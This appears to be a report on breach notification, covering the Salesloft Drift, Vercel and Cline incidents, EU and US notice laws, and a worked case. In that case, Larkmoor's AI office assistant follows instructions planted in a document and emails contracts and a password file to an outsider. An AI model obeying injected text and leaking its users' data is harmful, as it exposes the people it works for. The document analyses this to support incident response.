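### What Salesloft told Drift's customers

In an alert on 20 August 2025, Salesloft said it had detected "a security issue in the Drift application". According to Krebs on Security (2025), it asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would invalidate their old tokens, but did not indicate that anyone had stolen the tokens. An administrator could follow this instruction and still have no reason to look for large exports or replace keys that staff had pasted into support tickets.

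Some customers received more information privately. Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare on 23 August that thieves had abused the connection. Workday, which makes personnel and finance software, learned of the problem that day, disconnected Drift and began checking which of its own suppliers used it. Workday dates Salesloft's public confirmation of an intruder to 26 August, the day Google published its report, while IT Brew (2025) dates a Salesloft statement about credential theft to 25 August. A customer who relied on public notices therefore lost five or six days in which a stolen cloud key might still have worked.

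Daily Security Review's *Salesloft Breach Exposes OAuth Tokens Used in Salesforce Data-Theft Campaign* repeated Salesloft's mistaken assurance that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler passed on a similar assessment, then published a correction the day after Google widened its warning. Until then, a company that used Drift only with its email could reasonably have done nothing.

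Salesloft may not have known much on 20 August, since it announced only a week later that it had hired Mandiant to investigate. It could still have told customers that it had revoked the tokens and did not know whether anyone had used them. LeanData's *Security Notice* (2025) shows how to write under uncertainty. LeanData, whose customers also use Salesforce, told them that if they had authorised a Salesforce token through Drift, the token "may have been compromised" and strangers may have accessed their Salesforce data. The warning was conditional, but each customer could check whether they had authorised such a token. LeanData had an easier task, because by early September others had worked out most of what happened.

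Cloudflare had to notify its own customers because the thieves had copied their support tickets. It did so by 2 September, through email and banners in its control panel, according to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare confirms data breach linked to Salesloft Drift supply chain compromise*. It told them to treat anything they had shared in a ticket as compromised. Cloudflare could not know whether the thieves had read every ticket, but it knew they had copied the tickets, which is much better evidence than access alone.

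### What Vercel published

Vercel's first update on 19 April 2026, at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time, gave the identifier of Context.ai's OAuth application. Vercel explained the origin of the attack at 6:01 that evening. Publishing the identifier first gave other companies about seven more hours to search for the application.

An application's identifier only distinguishes it from the others a user has approved. It is not secret and doesn't grant access to anything. A Google Workspace administrator could therefore search for it without knowing how the attack worked, and Vercel asked administrators to do so immediately. Vercel had good reason to publish the identifier instead of sharing it privately, because most of the application's users were probably not Vercel's customers.

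Vercel also kept a dated list of changes to its bulletin, so readers could see when its estimate changed and how. On 20 April it clarified what it meant by "compromised" credentials, and on 22 and 23 April it published the results of its wider search. It notified the additional customers too.

The bulletin gives no dates for the attacker's access, so an administrator who found the application in their company's list had to guess how far back to search. The administrator also had to look up the application's scopes, which the bulletin doesn't list, to learn whether the attacker could have reached mail, files or something else.

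### What Cline told a researcher

On 11 February 2026, Cline wrote that "No action is required by Cline users". Six days later, somebody used the company's exposed npm token. Khan published Cline's sentence in a record of his correspondence with the company, and there is no sign that Cline issued it as a public notice.

Two days earlier, Khan had publicly advised people not to update Cline's command-line program from npm until the company had dealt with the risk. He had no proof of a theft, but anyone who followed his advice until 17 February avoided the altered release by running a slightly older version for a week.

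Cline's later advisory, reproduced in OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), is much more useful. It names the affected version and the unaffected products, then gives users steps that a developer could finish in a few minutes: installing version 2.4.0 or later, checking the version number, and removing OpenClaw if they didn't want it.

Cline's first message also suggests that an engineer should read external statements before they go out, because an engineer is most likely to know whether anyone has tested the old token. This would change a common division of work. In CoSAI's sample table of roles, communications staff write external statements, legal staff are accountable for them, the incident commander is consulted and engineers are only informed.

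### The legal duties

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Larkmoor is the controller of its customer records, and the assistant's vendor is probably a processor. The EU also regulates cybersecurity in important sectors through NIS2 and in finance through DORA. Every US state has its own breach law.

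| Law | Who tells whom | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33(1) | Controller tells the data protection authority | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible |
| GDPR, Article 33(2) | Processor tells the controller | Any personal data breach | Without undue delay |
| GDPR, Article 34 | Controller tells the people affected | A breach likely to put them at high risk | Without undue delay |
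| NIS2, Article 23 | Larger firms in listed sectors tell a national cybersecurity body | An incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report a month after that |
| DORA, Article 19 | Financial firms tell their supervisor | A "major" incident in their computer systems | 4 hours after classifying it as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware, with later reports |
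| US state laws | Businesses tell residents and often the state's attorney general | Someone without authority acquires, or in some states accesses, listed kinds of personal data | Often 30 to 60 days, or "without unreasonable delay" |

A processor must tell the controller about a personal data breach even if it considers the risk small. Article 33(2) of the GDPR leaves that judgement to the controller, which knows whose data it is. Many US states similarly require a company that holds data for another business to tell that business promptly. Contracts may set shorter deadlines than these laws.

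If Larkmoor is in the EU, the GDPR is the main law to consider. With twelve employees, it is almost certainly too small for NIS2, and DORA doesn't cover makers of lighting controls. A bank with the same hijacked assistant might have to report under both DORA and the GDPR. Reporting under NIS2 and DORA depends on disruption to services as well as on personal data, so an agent that only deleted files could trigger a report without leaking anything.

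US laws protect a narrower range of data, typically a name together with something like a Social Security number or bank login. Names and business addresses in a contract usually don't qualify. Larkmoor's payroll records probably would, but the logs show that nobody opened them.

### The EU's proposed changes

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the GDPR's rules on notifying authorities of breaches, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Controllers would have 96 hours to report a breach, and would have to report only those likely to put people at high risk (LexBlog, 2025). Companies would report through a single EU website, which would also take notices under NIS2 and DORA.

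The EU's data protection bodies supported the longer deadline and higher threshold in February 2026, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* (2026). They also began preparing a common form for breach notices. They adopted it for consultation on 10 June, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. It accepts the 96-hour deadline, as Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reports, but rejects the single website. The Council instead wants a reporting point in each country and a central point for information, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). White writes in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*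 that talks can begin once the European Parliament has its own position. The 72-hour rule therefore still applies in late 2026.

Larkmoor confirmed the leak by three o'clock on Thursday, so its 72 hours end on Sunday afternoon. An extra day would move the deadline to Monday, when somebody is in the office. The higher threshold would matter more, because the firm might not have to notify the authority at all. That would spare a small firm some work, but the authority might then never notice that several customers of the same supplier had lost contracts in one week.

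A single reporting website would be of limited help. Hickman, in comments published by the law firm White & Case (2026), points out that one incident can involve reporting duties that the website doesn't cover, and that authorities in several countries may still act on the same facts.

### Whether readable data counts as a breach

The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. Larkmoor's assistant could have opened 18,400 messages but did not open most of them. On the definition's plain wording, being able to read a message does not count as access to it.

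The stricter view, that data should be treated as taken when no one knows whether it was, has some support in guidance from the European Data Protection Board. Under that guidance, the owner of a lost USB stick containing unencrypted personal data must report the loss, even though they often can't tell whether anyone read the data.

The comparison only partly fits Larkmoor's customer database. The board counts losing the stick as a breach in itself because it makes the data unavailable to its owner. Larkmoor still has its database. It lost control of the password, which a stranger could have used for two days, but the firm has no evidence of a login.

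Under the same guidance, a controller becomes "aware" when it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data, and it may investigate briefly first. Larkmoor is reasonably certain about the contracts, which contain the signatories' names and contact details. The state of the database affects only how large the breach may be. Article 33 allows approximate numbers and reporting in stages, so Larkmoor can report the contracts now and list the state of the database as unknown.

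The firm should report by Sunday. The contracts alone might pose little risk to anyone, but the firm can't honestly say that a risk from the database is unlikely. If it had found the planted paragraph but no sign that the assistant obeyed it, the firm would have had much less reason to report and could have recorded the episode internally while it checked the logs.

US laws handle the uncertainty differently. California's law applies when an unauthorized person has acquired the data "or is reasonably believed" to have done so. New York's also covers access, and lets a business consider signs that someone viewed, used or altered the data. Neither law treats every file an agent could access as stolen.

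### Notice before the facts are in

The main argument for early notice is that other people can act on incomplete information. A customer can replace a key in ten minutes without knowing how the thief got it. An operator can save logs that it would otherwise delete next week. The Drift and Cline cases support this argument.

Early notices can also mislead. Salesloft's narrow description spread to advisers who had no way to check it. After repeated false alarms, people learn to ignore warnings. These are good reasons for a firm to be careful about what it claims in a notice, but weaker reasons to delay, since it can send a short notice that states what it doesn't know and when it will send the next one.

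A notice could also alert the attacker, who may then delete evidence or rush to use the remaining access. This risk justifies delaying a public notice until the firm has revoked the access, which took less than an hour at Larkmoor, but it doesn't justify delaying private contact with the mail provider. Larkmoor should telephone the supplier rather than email, because the intruder in the supplier's systems may be reading the supplier's email.

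If Larkmoor quotes the planted paragraph in an email, the recipient's AI assistant may follow the instructions in it. The firm should instead describe the paragraph and send the original only to people who need it, in a locked file that an assistant can't open by itself.

### Passing a revocation to another organisation

When Salesloft revoked Drift's tokens, there was no common system for telling every other affected service to do the same. Companies found out from emails, blog posts and news reports, and then each worked through its own settings pages. Parecki's draft for global token revocation wouldn't solve this by itself, because somebody still has to know where to send the request.

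The Shared Signals Framework, which the OpenID Foundation completed in September 2025, offers a way to pass such news between computers:

1. Two organisations set up a connection in advance. They agree which events to report and how to identify the same user in both systems.
2. When one of them ends a session or learns that a credential has changed, it sends a short signed message that names the user and the event.
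3. The other checks the signature and decides what to do, such as ending its own session with that user or asking for a new sign-in.

If Larkmoor's mail provider and the assistant's vendor had such a connection, the vendor could learn within seconds that the manager's access had ended. It could then pause the assistant's scheduled jobs. Without one, the vendor may find out only when the mail service refuses a request from its software.

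The framework works only between organisations that have already connected, and Drift could link to 58 outside tools. The framework's standard events cover things like sessions, credentials, accounts and devices. None of them means that an outsider has hijacked an agent, although the sender can attach a written reason. Receivers also have to be careful about reacting automatically, because an intruder who controlled one sender could lock people out of many other services. Somebody still has to write to customers to tell them to look for passwords in their support tickets, because a signal that a session has ended doesn't include that instruction.

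### Larkmoor's notices

At ten past four, the administrator sends this to the mail provider's security contact:

| Item | What Larkmoor writes |
|---|---|
| Application | Our office assistant, application identifier 5521-OA, connected to the manager's mailbox |
| Scopes | "Read mail" and "send mail" |
| Period | Tuesday 14:02 to Thursday 15:50, UTC+1 |
| What we know | An outsider planted instructions in a document. At 14:02:21 the assistant searched for contracts. At 14:02:55 it emailed them to an outside address, with a file containing a password. |
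| What we don't know | Whether anyone copied the assistant's access token, and why your log has three more requests on Tuesday than the assistant's history |
| What we have done | Paused the assistant, and revoked its grant at 15:10 on Thursday |
| What we ask of you | Keep all records for this period. Confirm that you now refuse the old token. Check whether this application has sent mail to the same address from other customers' mailboxes. |
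| Contact and next update | The administrator's direct telephone number; Friday at noon |

The notice also includes the outside address so the provider can search for it. It omits the password because the provider doesn't need it and the email may be forwarded.

The first six items can go to the assistant's vendor almost unchanged. The administrator asks the vendor for its server records of the three extra requests and asks whether the assistant could ever read its own credentials. The vendor should also check whether other customers' assistants have opened a document containing the same paragraph. The code host gets a shorter notice about the developer's key, with a request to check whether the key has been used from unfamiliar machines.

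The parties to the contracts need less detail, and they get it the same afternoon:

> On Tuesday an outsider caused our AI assistant to email a copy of our contract with you to an address we don't recognise. The copy includes the names and contact details of the people who signed it. We have stopped the assistant and are still investigating. If anyone mentions this contract and asks you to change payment details, please call us on the number you already have before doing anything. We will write again on Monday.

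Larkmoor holds off writing to everyone in the customer database, which contains names, delivery addresses and past orders, because it can't yet tell them whether anyone has looked at their details or what they should do about it. The firm gives itself until Monday to see whether the web host or a backup has a longer record of logins. If the database had also contained passwords or bank details, the firm should have written on Thursday without waiting for the record, because customers could have changed a password or called their bank that evening.
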